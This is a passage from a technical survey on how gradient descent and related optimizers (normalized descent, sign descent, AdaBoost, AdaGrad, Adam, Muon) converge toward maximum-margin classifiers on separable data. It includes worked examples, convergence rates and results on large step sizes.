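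If the separable part is empty, the weights stay bounded and the maximum-margin direction plays no role. A single mislabeled example can cause this. Suppose we add an input at (1, 1) with the wrong label to the three-point example, which gives the signed example (-1, -1). If a vector has a nonnegative margin on (-1, -1), its margins on (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) sum to zero or less. If neither of those is negative, both are zero, so the vector is zero. Only the zero vector therefore has a nonnegative margin on every example, so the separable part is empty.

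Gradient descent on the logistic loss then converges to a finite vector, about (0.90, -0.03). This vector still classifies the three correctly labeled points correctly, but it is 47 degrees from the diagonal, and its normalized margin on those points is 0.45, while the maximum possible is 1.41. The exponential loss, which penalizes the mislabeled example more heavily, gives about (0.61, -0.14). On separable data, the two losses lead to the same limiting direction because only their tails matter. Here, the mislabeled example keeps a negative margin, where the slopes of the two losses are very different.

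The outcome depends on whether the model has a spare feature it can use to fit the mislabeled point. Suppose a third feature is zero for the three correct points and turns the mislabeled one into (-1, -1, 1). The data are separable again, and the hard-margin solution is (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first two weights are the same as without the error, so predictions don't change for new inputs whose third feature is zero. The large third weight serves only to fit the wrong label, and it reduces the normalized margin to 0.47, a third of its former value. Real features are rarely nonzero only for mislabeled points, so a weight that fits one wrong label usually affects other predictions too.

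### The intercept

Leaving out the intercept can make separable data inseparable. If the input 1 has label -1 and the input 3 has label +1, a boundary at 2 separates them. But multiplying each input by its label gives the signed examples -1 and 3, and no single weight gives both a positive margin. Appending a constant 1 to each input turns the signed examples into (-1, -1) and (3, 1), and the weight vector (1, -2) gives both positive margins.

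The drawback is the extra b² in the objective, which can visibly change the boundary even with two examples. Suppose the input (2, 0) has label +1 and the input (0, 1) has label -1. The usual support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them, giving w = (0.8, -0.4) and b = -0.6. Both inputs are 1.12 from the boundary. Adding b² to the objective gives w = (2/3, -2/3) and b = -1/3. This turns the boundary by about 18 degrees and reduces each input's distance from it to 1.06.

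The extra term also makes the result depend on where the origin is. Without the term, adding the same vector to every input only moves the boundary with the data, because b can adjust without penalty. When the term penalizes b, the shift can also turn the boundary, so centring the inputs before training can change the classifier that gradient descent approaches.

The size of the constant feature controls the strength of this effect. If the constant is c instead of 1, the intercept is b = cv, where v is the weight on that feature, and the penalty on v² becomes a penalty on b²/c². *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) uses this rescaling to handle an intercept with its own learning rate. Training b with step size η′ and w with step size η is equivalent to choosing c² = η′/η, so the limit minimizes ‖w‖² + (η/η′)b². A larger η′/η therefore brings the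 limit closer to the usual support vector machine. The ratio between the two step sizes thus affects the limiting direction, even though a common step size does not.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear model has one weight vector for each class, w₁ to w_K, and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y. One can write it as

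log(1 + the sum over k ≠ y of exp(-(w_y - w_k)·x)).

The loss depends only on the differences between the correct class's score and the other scores. When these differences are large, the loss is close to the sum of the exponentials of their negatives. Each training example then acts like K - 1 signed examples in a binary problem, one for each wrong class. The weight vector of that binary problem is w₁ to w_K placed end to end.

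The multiclass theorem has the form that this comparison suggests. For almost all separable data sets and small enough steps, Soudry and colleagues prove that w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t plus a bounded residual, for every class k. The vectors ŵ_k solve the multiclass hard-margin problem:

minimize ‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_K‖² subject to w_y·x ≥ w_k·x + 1 for every example and every wrong class k.

With two classes, the solution is w₁ = ŵ/2 and w₂ = -ŵ/2, where ŵ is the binary hard-margin solution, so the boundary is the same as before. With more classes, each constraint that holds with equality pairs an example with one wrong class, so an image of a cat might affect the boundary between cats and dogs but not the one between cats and lorries.

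Ravi, Scott, Soudry and Wang (2024) study multiclass losses other than cross-entropy in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data*. They use a framework by Wang and Scott, which *The Implicit Bias of Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Multiclass Data* (2026) also uses. The framework identifies two properties that cross-entropy shares with many other losses: renumbering the classes only renumbers the losses in the same way, and the loss on an example depends only on the differences between the correct class's score and the other scores. These differences replace the binary margin, so one can ask how fast a multiclass loss falls as they grow.

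### Minibatches and momentum

The theorem describes full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Most training instead uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random sample, or minibatch. Soudry and colleagues repeated their synthetic experiment with stochastic gradient descent and saw similar convergence toward the maximum-margin direction. They report that Nacson and coauthors later proved this behaviour.

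Separability makes the result plausible. Random sampling usually adds noise that persists unless the step size shrinks, because the gradients of different examples point in different directions even at the minimum of the loss. On separable data, one vector can classify every example correctly. As the margins grow, the gradient of each example goes to zero, and so does the sampling noise. Each minibatch step is still a sum of signed examples with positive weights, and over many steps the minibatches include every example.

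Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. In an experiment on a small data set, Soudry and colleagues used a fraction of 0.9 and found no qualitative change in the limit. They did not prove this, but a rough calculation supports it. Late in training the gradient changes very little from one step to the next, so momentum multiplies the effective step size by about 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. By the equation for the residual, that adds about log 10, or 2.3, to the margin of every support vector and leaves the limiting direction unchanged.

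## How long does convergence take, and do larger steps help?

Because w grows only like log t, its direction settles slowly. From the formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), Soudry and colleagues derive four rates for small fixed steps on almost all separable data sets:

- The loss falls like 1/t.
- The distance between w/‖w‖ and ŵ/‖ŵ‖ falls like 1/log t.
- One minus the cosine of the angle between w and ŵ falls like 1/(log t)².
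- The gap between the normalized margin and its maximum falls like 1/log t.

The second rate holds because the residual stays bounded while the length of w grows like log t. The third rate is the square of the second, since 1 - cos θ is about θ²/2 for a small angle θ. The margin gap shrinks in proportion to θ rather than θ², because several support vectors usually tie for the smallest margin at the maximum-margin direction, and a tilt that raises one of their margins lowers another in proportion to the tilt.

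On degenerate data, the rate for the distance has an extra factor of log log t, and the rate for the cosine term has an extra factor of (log log t)². Soudry and colleagues also construct data for which none of the rates can be improved, except possibly for these factors. Halving the remaining angle requires roughly squaring the number of steps, which also roughly squares the loss.

### Nine copies of one example

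An example with an exact solution shows how slow this is. Take the signed example (0.5, 1.5) nine times and (1.5, 0.5) once, with gradient flow on the summed exponential loss. Copies don't change the hard-margin problem, so the limit is still the diagonal. Let a be the margin of the repeated example and b the margin of the single one. The squared length of each example is 2.5 and their dot product is 1.5, so the margins grow at the rates

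a′ = 2.5 · 9exp(-a) + 1.5 exp(-b) and b′ = 1.5 · 9exp(-a) + 2.5 exp(-b).

If the nine copies together carry the same weight as the single example, with 9exp(-a) = exp(-b) = 1/(4t), both rates equal 1/t. This is consistent with a = log(36t) and b = log(4t), so these margins solve the equations exactly. The loss is 1/(2t). Converted back to weights, the component of w along the diagonal is 0.707 log t + 1.757, and the component perpendicular to it is always log 9/√2, or 1.554. The angle from the limit is therefore

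arctan(1.554/(0.707 log t + 1.757)).

| Time t | Loss | Angle from the limit | Normalized margin (maximum 1.414) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13° | 1.22 |
| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7° | 1.31 |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.2° | 1.36 |

The angle doesn't fall to one degree until about t = 10⁵⁴. This solution doesn't pass through w = 0, but the flow that starts there approaches it. That flow's angle is 11.7 degrees at t = 1,000 and 7.5 degrees at t = 1,000,000.

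With k copies instead of nine, the perpendicular component becomes log k/√2, so the angle reaches θ at time k^(1/tan θ)/(4√k). Coming within ten degrees takes about 20,000 units of time with nine copies and about 5 billion with 99. Even with two copies, coming within one degree takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ units.

Ji and Telgarsky prove a general form of this dependence. For the exponential loss with a fixed step size and data drawn from a density, the distance to the limit direction is at most of order log n/log t, where n is the number of examples. They also show that the factor log n is sometimes unavoidable. Up to a reflection, their dataset has one signed example at (0.1, 0) and n - 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2), and the limit direction is (1, 0). Although the copies are not support vectors, they increase the second coordinate of w by at least log(n/2) early in training, and no later step decreases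 it.

A different loss does not remove the logarithm. Nacson and colleagues show that among the loss tails they study, no fixed-step rate for the margin is faster than 1/log t, and that the exponential tail attains this rate. A lighter tail, with slope exp(-u²), slows the growth of w, and their bound on the margin gap weakens to 1/√(log t), which some data sets attain. A heavier tail speeds up the growth of w, but this doesn't help, as the nine copies show. With slope exp(-√u), margins grow roughly like (log t)². The two examples balance when √a - √b = log 9, so a - b grows like 2 log 9 · log t. Relative to the margins, this difference is about 2 log 9/log t, twice as large as under the exponential loss.

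### Dividing the gradient by the loss

Fixed steps are slow because the gradient shrinks in proportion to the loss. Normalized gradient descent compensates by dividing the gradient by the loss:

w(t+1) = w(t) - η̂(t) ∇L(w(t))/L(w(t)) = w(t) + η̂(t) v(t),

where v is again the weighted average of the signed examples. If no example is longer than 1, v has a length between γ and 1 throughout training, so the steps no longer die out. In terms of ordinary gradient descent, the step size is η̂/L, which grows exponentially when η̂ is constant.

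Nacson and colleagues prove that with η̂(t) = 1/√(t+1) and the exponential loss, the margin gap shrinks like log t/√t. They needed decreasing steps because the usual smoothness argument charges each step an error proportional to η̂². With a constant η̂, these errors add up to a fixed fraction of the total progress, which is too much to prove that the margin reaches its maximum. Ji and Telgarsky's mirror-descent analysis keeps the total error bounded. For the exponential loss, a start at zero and values of η̂ that never increase or exceed 1, it gives

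margin gap ≤ (1 + log n)/(γ [η̂(0) + … + η̂(t-1)]).

With an ordinary fixed step, the sum in the denominator of this inequality grows only like log t. With η̂ = 1, the sum is t, so the gap shrinks like 1/t. The distance to the limit direction then shrinks like (log n)/t for data drawn from a density. Ji and Telgarsky prove a similar 1/t margin rate for the logistic loss after an initial period of (256 log n)²/γ² steps.

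In the nine-copies example, each normalized step with η̂ = 0.4 moves w by 0.566 along the diagonal, and the perpendicular component settles at 1.554 as before. The angle between w and the diagonal falls to one degree after about 160 steps. With normalization, w follows almost the same path as it does without it, but no longer slows down along the way.

Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, improve the rate again by working on the problem that the example weights solve, which is to find the shortest weighted average of the signed examples. Normalized gradient descent with η̂ = 1 approaches the minimum of that problem at a rate of 1/t. Nesterov's acceleration, a classical method that combines each step with a memory of earlier ones, approaches it at 1/t². Translated back into a rule for w, the accelerated method is

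g(t) = [t/(t+1)] · [g(t-1) + v(t)], w(t+1) = w(t) + g(t) + v(t).

This is a form of momentum, but it differs from ordinary momentum with a fraction of 0.9, where the memory never amounts to more than about ten steps. Here the fraction t/(t+1) tends to 1. Written out, g(t) is the sum of j·v(j)/(t+1) for j from 1 to t, and these coefficients add up to t/2. The steps therefore lengthen in proportion to t, and w grows like t². Ji and colleagues prove that the margin gap is at most

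4(1 + log n)(1 + 2 log(t+1))/(γ(t+1)²).

For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, this guarantees a gap below 0.01 after about 670 steps, compared with about 7,900 under the bound for normalized gradient descent. Also, 2‖g(t)‖/t is never smaller than the maximum margin γ, so a user who doesn't know γ can subtract the current normalized margin from 2‖g(t)‖/t to get an upper bound on the remaining gap.

| Method | Bound on the margin gap after t steps |
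|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed step size | order 1/log t |
| Normalized, η̂ = 1/√(t+1) (Nacson and colleagues) | order log t/√t |
| Normalized, η̂ = 1 (Ji and Telgarsky) | order 1/t |
| Dual acceleration (Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky) | order log t/t² |

Ji and Telgarsky caution that practitioners rarely use step sizes that grow exponentially, and that it is unclear whether the idea carries over to deep learning. Nacson and colleagues tried the idea on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. After 7,800 full-batch steps, the test error was 6.93% with normalized gradients and 9.90% without. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay reached 4.45% on the same network, so the experiment gives little reason to replace the standard method. It also doesn't show that a larger margin caused the improvement from normalization.

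### How soon the direction is roughly right

The 1/log t rate describes the end of training. Early on, w often turns most of the way towards the limit within a short time, as Bao observes in simulations, and in the nine-copies example the flow from zero starts only 22 degrees away. Bao's analysis of this early stage follows the cosine c of the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction u*. Under gradient flow on the averaged exponential loss, with examples no longer than 1, c rises at the rate

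(L/‖w‖) · v·(u* - c u), where u = w/‖w‖.

The loss L falls like 1/t and ‖w‖ grows like log t. As long as the dot product stays above some constant κ > 0, the cosine rises at a rate of at least a constant times 1/(t log t), and the integral of 1/(t log t) grows like log log t. Bao proves a bound of this form, extends it to gradient descent with small steps, and proves a lower bound of the same form on the alignment error.

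The cosine can't exceed 1, so growth like log log t can't continue forever. The proof guarantees a positive κ only until c reaches a level that depends on the data. This level is at least γ, and it rises to about √γ when the average of the signed examples has a margin close to 1 under u*. For γ = 0.1, cosines of γ and √γ correspond to angles of 84 and 72 degrees.

When training starts at zero, the cosine c is at least γ from the first step onwards, and proving this doesn't require the theorem. The vector w is then a sum of signed examples with positive coefficients, and each signed example has length at most 1 and a component of at least γ along u*.

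The constants weaken the result further. The coefficient of log log t in Bao's guarantee is κγ²/2, and κ is at most γ. With γ = 0.1, the coefficient is at most 0.0005, so the guarantee ensures a rise of 0.1 in the cosine only when log log t is near 200. The lower bound has a coefficient of order 1/γ², so the two bounds have the same form but are very far apart. They identify the mechanism of early alignment but do not explain its speed in the simulations, and Bao lists improving the alignment level as an open problem.

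### Steps that make the loss oscillate

The fixed-step rates so far assume that every step lowers the loss. Standard theory guarantees this when the step size η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. In practice, networks often train with larger steps. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability because the largest curvature hovers around 2/η. The loss oscillates from step to step but still falls over longer periods.

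A two-example data set shows the same kind of oscillation in a linear classifier. The signed examples are (1, 0.1) and (-0.5, 0.1), the limit direction is (0, 1), and the largest normalized margin is 0.1. For the summed logistic loss, step sizes below about 6.4 are safe. With η = 100 and w starting at zero, the loss goes from 1.4 to 11.5, 23, 34.5, 8.5, 20 and 31.5. Each step corrects the misclassified example so strongly that it often misclassifies the other one. The changes to the first weight largely cancel, but every step also increases the second weight by a small amount. After 14 steps, w is about (-11, 137) and classifies both examples correctly. One step later, the loss is about 10⁻⁵. With a step size of 5, the loss after 15 steps is still about 0.8.

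Gradient descent with η = 100 would fail on the exponential loss. The first step gives the second example a margin of -23, where the slope of the loss is about 10¹⁰, so the next step is about 5 × 10¹¹ long. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, which limits every step. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* proves that the exponential loss can diverge at large step sizes, while the logistic loss falls like 1/t at any constant step size, provided that the support vectors span the data and all have positive dual weights.

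The loss can oscillate only if some pair of signed examples (examples multiplied by their labels) has a negative dot product. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) points out that if the examples have length at most 1 and γ is at least 1/√2, each signed example lies within 45 degrees of the maximum-margin direction. No two signed examples then have a negative dot product, so no step lowers any margin, and the loss falls at every step size.

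If oscillation occurs, it stops permanently once the averaged loss drops below 1/η. The curvature of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself when the examples have length at most 1, so from then on the step size is within the safe range. In 2024, Jingfeng Wu and coauthors gave the first general answer to how long gradient descent takes to reach this threshold, which Crawshaw and Liu (2026) restate in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*. Before the transition, every step raises the component of w along u* by at least a constant times γ. The length of w stays below roughly η/γ, so for large η the unstable phase lasts at most about η/γ² steps. Afterwards the loss falls like 1/(γ²ηs), where s counts the further steps. With a budget of T steps and η proportional to γ²T, the final loss is of order 1/(γ⁴T²), up to logarithmic factors, instead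 of the usual 1/(γ²T).

If the unstable phase were shorter, even larger steps would help. For data in two dimensions, Crawshaw and Liu prove that its length has a bound independent of η, of order n/γ + log(1/γ)/γ². The low-loss region is a wedge around the maximum-margin direction that widens farther from the origin. To stay outside it, w has to keep jumping across, and the jumps must be longer the farther out w is. Each jump multiplies the component of w along u* by at least 1 + γ². This component is at least ηγ/2 after the first step and can't exceed roughly η/γ, so the number of jumps has a bound that depends on γ but not on η. The transition time also didn't grow with the step size in an experiment with 256 images of handwritten digits, and Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the same holds in every dimension.

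Two papers from October 2026 addressed the conjecture. Gong and Li prove that in any dimension the unstable phase lasts at most C(log η)^p steps once η is large enough, where p depends only on the margin and the rank of the data (the number of dimensions that the examples span). With η = 1/ε, the loss then reaches ε in a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε). The exponent can be large, and their formula gives p = 37 for rank 10 and γ = 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the new bound drops below the older linear one only at step sizes above about 10⁹², so the result improves how the time scales but has no direct practical use.

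Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, settle the dependence on the step size. For n examples in d dimensions and a small enough fixed margin, the longest possible unstable phase grows exactly in proportion to

(log η)^min(n-2, d-2),

up to constant factors. This disproves the conjecture, since the exponent is positive as soon as there are at least three examples in at least three dimensions. It also lowers Gong and Li's exponent for rank 10 from 37 to 8.

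Two dimensions are special because w can oscillate along only one line perpendicular to u*. With more dimensions, an example can have a large margin and almost no weight for a long time while the others drive the updates. Those updates gradually reduce its margin until its weight is large enough to push w away, and then the process repeats. Wen and colleagues construct data on which this happens about log η times, and each additional interacting example multiplies the count by another log η. In their simulation with three examples in three dimensions, the loss continues to oscillate after all three are correctly classified.

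The worst-case data in this theorem may change with η, so a different result can hold for a fixed data set. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, show that for any fixed separable data set, the transition time stops growing once η passes a threshold that depends on the data. They also prove that in three or more dimensions no threshold works for all data sets with the same n and γ. In their argument, they analyze w/η. As η grows, the weight of each example in the gradient tends to 1 if the example is misclassified and to 0 if it is classified correctly. Gradient descent then behaves like the perceptron algorithm, which adds up misclassified examples and stops when none are left. The perceptron needs at most about 4n/γ² steps, where γ is a margin defined for several classes. After that, choosing a larger η brings the loss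 below any target in the same number of steps.

### What large steps do to the margin

The perceptron stops at the first separator it finds, whatever its margin. In Musat and Boumal's theorem, the loss becomes small because w is long, and the direction of w need not be close to its limit.

On the nine-copies data, one large step can make the loss tiny while leaving the direction far from the maximum-margin direction. Starting from zero, a step with η = 10 on the summed logistic loss gives w = (30, 70). The margins are 120 and 80, so the loss is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The direction is still 22 degrees from the diagonal, with a normalized margin of 1.05 out of a maximum of 1.41. When gradient flow on the exponential loss reaches the same loss value, its direction is 1.5 degrees from the diagonal. Further training at the same step size barely helps, because the gradient has almost vanished. Raising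 the smaller margin from 80 to 81 would take about 4 × 10³³ steps.

For the summed exponential loss, the normalized margin is at least -log L/‖w‖. This bound also holds almost exactly for the logistic loss when the loss is small, so the ratio can be used to check a training run. In the oscillating example above, the ratio after 15 steps is 11.2/138, or 0.081. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the same loss with a normalized margin of about 0.098, close to the maximum of 0.1, but it takes far more steps.

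With small steps, the loss and the margin improve together because each unit of distance that w travels raises -log L by at least γ, as the proof for gradient flow showed. A large step breaks this link because it can add a lot of length to w in a direction that does little more than separate the data.

The main results of Crawshaw and Liu, Gong and Li, and Wen and colleagues bound the loss or the time until it starts to fall steadily, so they don't show that large steps find the maximum-margin classifier any sooner. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* gives a rate of 1/log t for the direction at any constant step size, under the same conditions on the support vectors, but Gong and Li note that the constants in this result grow exponentially with η. The single large step above suggests why some such dependence is hard to avoid. With step size η, that step gives the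 lone example a margin of 8η, and w then barely moves for on the order of exp(8η)/η steps.

Step sizes can also grow without causing oscillation. In *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) fix an increasing schedule in advance from the margin γ and the starting point. Let S be γ² times the sum of all earlier step sizes. Once S is large, the next step size η is S/(2 log² S). This keeps η below 1/L, where the curvature bound makes every step safe. Under this rule log S grows like (1.5γ²t)^(1/3), so the guaranteed loss falls faster than any power of t, though somewhat more slowly than an exponential. Because η is at most 1/L, each step is at most as long as a normalized step with η̂ = 1. This suggests that the schedule would also speed up the margin's convergence, but the paper's guarantee covers only the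 loss.

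## Do Adam, Muon and other optimizers reach the same classifier?

For gradient descent, the step size affects how quickly the weights approach the maximum-margin direction, but not the direction itself. The limiting direction does depend on how an optimizer turns the gradient into a step. Most large neural networks are trained with Adam or, more recently, Muon, and neither steps simply in the direction of the negative gradient.

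### Steepest descent in other norms

Among all steps of a given Euclidean length, the one along the negative gradient lowers the loss fastest. Steepest descent generalizes this by measuring the length of a step in any norm. Two other norms are useful here:

- The max-norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value. A step of max-norm η can change every weight by η at once, so the loss falls fastest when every weight moves by exactly η in its own downhill direction. This is sign descent, because the direction depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries.
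- The sum norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, so all the weights share one budget. The loss falls fastest when the weight with the largest gradient entry gets the whole budget. This is coordinate descent.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm maximizes the margin in that norm, which is the smallest margin in the training set divided by that norm of w. Their theorem holds for the exponential loss, any separable data set and any starting point, as long as the step sizes stay within a bound.

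The short proof for gradient flow still works if we measure distances in the chosen norm. Let γ be the largest margin that any vector of norm 1 achieves. Moving along the vector that achieves it lowers the loss L at a rate of at least γL, and moving in the steepest direction lowers it at least as fast. So each unit of distance still raises -log L by at least γ, and the rest of the proof is the same.

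The theorem guarantees the maximum margin, but more than one direction may attain it. If the only signed example is (3, 0), every vector (1, c) with c between -1 and 1 has the largest possible max-norm margin. Gunasekar and colleagues also found that the result does not carry over to the squared loss, where the solution that steepest descent reaches can depend on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, that solution need not be the shortest one in the chosen norm.

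### One example, three classifiers

A single signed example, z = (3, 1), is enough to show that the three norms give different maximum-margin directions. The negative gradient always points along (3, 1), so each method, if started at zero, moves in its limiting direction from the first step.

| Norm | Optimizer | Direction | Largest margin at norm 1 | Share of the example's score from the first feature |
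|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 90% |
| Max-norm | Sign descent | (1, 1) | 4 | 75% |
| Sum norm | Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3 | 100% |

All three classifiers fit the training example, but sign descent's classifier predicts +1 for the input (-1, 2), while the other two predict -1.

The choice of optimizer thus affects how many features the classifier relies on, which matters when some of them are shortcuts. The difference grows with the number of features d. When d exceeds the number of examples n, it follows from linear programming that some maximum-margin solution for the sum norm has at most n nonzero weights. For the max-norm, some solution has at least d - n + 1 weights tied for the largest absolute value. With 1,000 features and 50 examples, such solutions use at most 50 features under the sum norm, while under the max-norm at least 951 features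 tie for the largest weight.

The optimizers also respond differently to a change of units. If we multiply the first feature by 10, the example becomes (30, 1). Under gradient descent, the first feature then contributes 900 times as much to the score as the second, up from 9 times. Under sign descent, the ratio rises from 3 to 30.

Different norms don't always give different classifiers. For the three-point example of the earlier sections, all three norms select the diagonal.

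### AdaBoost and AdaGrad

AdaBoost is a form of coordinate descent that was widely used long before this theory. It combines many weak classifiers, which may be only slightly better than chance, into one weighted vote. In each round, it puts more weight on the examples that the current vote handles badly, finds the weak classifier that does best on the reweighted examples, and increases that classifier's coefficient.

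If we treat each weak classifier's output as a feature, AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to exp(-w·z), as the gradient of the exponential loss does. It then chooses the weak classifier with the largest gradient entry, so it is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. With small enough steps, its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction in the sum norm. According to Gunasekar and colleagues, researchers had used this implicit preference to explain AdaBoost's accuracy on new data, which was puzzling at first.

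The limit on the step size is necessary. With exact line search, each step lowers the loss as far as possible along the chosen coordinate. In the one-point example, the loss keeps decreasing along (1, 0) without reaching a minimum, so the first step would be infinitely long. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rudin and coauthors that coordinate descent with exact line search can converge to a direction that does not maximize the margin.

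AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, has a less predictable limit because its limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. It divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that entry's past squares. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data, so early gradients permanently affect the scaling.

The one-point example shows how. Suppose that both sums start at G, and let S be the total of exp(-2w·z) over all steps. Late in training, the ratio of the first weight's steps to the second's approaches

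3√((G + S)/(G + 9S)).

If G is zero, the ratio is 1 and the limit is (1, 1), as with sign descent. If G is much larger than S, the ratio is close to 3, as with gradient descent. Smaller steps make the gradient shrink more slowly, which increases S and brings the limit closer to (1, 1).

### Adam without its stability constant

Adam replaces AdaGrad's growing sums with running averages, in which old gradients gradually lose their influence. For each weight it tracks an average m of recent gradients and an average v of their squares. The step is

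w(t+1) = w(t) - η m/(√v + ε),

with every operation applied to each weight separately. The stability constant ε prevents division by zero, and its usual value is 10⁻⁸.

Adam's update is proportional to m/(√v + ε), where m and v are running averages of the gradient g and its elementwise square. If g changes little from step to step, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. Without ε, their ratio is close to the sign of g, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that with ε = 0, full-batch Adam on the logistic or exponential loss also has the same limit as sign descent, attaining the maximum margin in the max-norm. Their theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, a starting gradient without zero entries, and a memory for v at least as long as that for m.

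The proof is difficult mainly because the gradient goes to zero, so a fixed error in m or √v would eventually exceed it. Zhang and colleagues show that the errors shrink along with the gradient. Relative to the gradient's overall scale, the error in m is of order η and the error in √v is of order √η. If η is proportional to t^(-a), the resulting bound on the margin gap is of order t^(-a/2) for a below 2/3 and t^(-(1-a)) for a between 2/3 and 1.

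Both rates are far better than the 1/log t of gradient descent with fixed steps because Adam's steps, like those of normalized gradient descent, don't shrink with the gradient. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the bound is again 1/log t.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on 50 Gaussian inputs with 50 features and random labels. They generated ten such data sets and used the one on which the Euclidean and max-norm solutions differed most. Over a million steps, gradient descent approached the maximum Euclidean margin and Adam approached the maximum max-norm margin. Setting Adam's ε to 10⁻⁸ instead of zero made no visible difference.

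*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the result to the cross-entropy loss with any number of classes. In this setting, the max-norm is the largest absolute entry of the whole weight matrix. The paper's best convergence rates are about t^(-1/2) for sign descent and t^(-1/3) for Adam, and neither depends on the number of classes.

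### Adam with its stability constant

An earlier theorem appears to contradict these results. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* that full-batch Adam with a positive ε and a constant step size converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. They also proved that momentum doesn't change the limit of gradient descent.

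Both theorems are correct. On separable data the gradient tends to zero, so any positive ε eventually dominates the denominator. Adam's step is then close to ηg/ε, which is a gradient descent step with the very large step size η/ε. How long this takes matters in practice.

In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) distinguish two events that are easy to confuse. Adam's updates start to follow the gradient long before the classifier itself turns towards the Euclidean solution.

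A simplified Adam on the one-point example shows the gap between them. In this version, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so each weight moves at the rate -g/(|g| + ε). The loss is exponential, ε is 10⁻⁸, the weights start at zero, and progress is the sum of the step sizes so far.

When the step sizes sum to about 6.2, the updates point within about 3 degrees of (3, 1), the Euclidean direction. But w is still within 3 degrees of (1, 1), because nearly all of its length comes from the earlier, sign-like steps. From then on w grows only logarithmically, as in ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't get halfway from (1, 1) to (3, 1) until the step sizes sum to about 1.3 × 10⁸.

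The step-size schedule determines how many steps that takes:

| Step size at step t | Steps until the updates follow the gradient | Steps until the classifier is halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,200 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.1/√t | 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1/t | 290 | a number with 56 million digits |

Fan and Szepesvári prove that this pattern is general for full-batch Adam when ε is small and no classifier is optimal in both norms. They study step sizes proportional to (t+1)^(-a), with a above 1/3 and at most 1. If a is below 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order

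(log(1/ε))^(1/(1-a)).

At that time, the max-norm margin is still close to its maximum, and the gap vanishes as ε goes to zero. The number of steps needed to close a fixed part of the gap in the Euclidean margin grows like a power of 1/ε. If a equals 1, the first time is a power of 1/ε and the second is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

The reason is the same as in the example. By the time the gradient has shrunk to the size of ε, the length of w is of order log(1/ε). To turn w by a fixed angle, the later steps must cover a comparable distance. That distance grows only like the logarithm of the sum of the step sizes, so the sum has to reach a power of 1/ε.

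The paper's experiments agree with these predictions. Fan and Szepesvári ran Adam on eight synthetic data sets, each with 64 examples and 128 features, with a equal to 1/2 and ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹¹. At the smallest ε, after Adam's updates had come within about 6% of a pure gradient step, an average of 83% of the gap between the Euclidean margin of the max-norm solution and the maximum Euclidean margin remained.

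They also trained a small two-layer network with a constant step size to distinguish handwritten threes from sixes. Exact maximum margins are hard to compute for a network, so they used the margins reached by sign descent and gradient descent as reference points. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the network typically fitted all 100 training images after 5 updates, and its updates followed the gradient after about 3,000 updates. After 100,000 updates, the median run still had 70% of the gap between the two reference margins left to close. No run with this ε closed half of the gap, but three of the eight runs with ε = 10⁻⁴ did.

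For training runs of ordinary length, the max-norm margin therefore describes full-batch Adam better, although the Euclidean margin describes its eventual limit. For AdamW, the common variant with weight decay, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li. If AdamW's weights converge, their limit satisfies the optimality conditions for minimizing the loss under a bound on the max-norm.

### Muon and the spectral margin

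The norms so far apply to a list of weights. The weights of a multiclass classifier or a neural network layer form a matrix W, which has other norms as well. A matrix scales inputs along perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen an input. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of the entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The spectral margin of W is its smallest margin on any training example divided by its spectral norm.

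Spectral descent, which is steepest descent in the spectral norm, keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors but sets all its positive singular values to 1, much as sign descent replaces each entry with its sign. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent converges to the maximum spectral margin in multiclass problems at a rate of about t^(-1/2).

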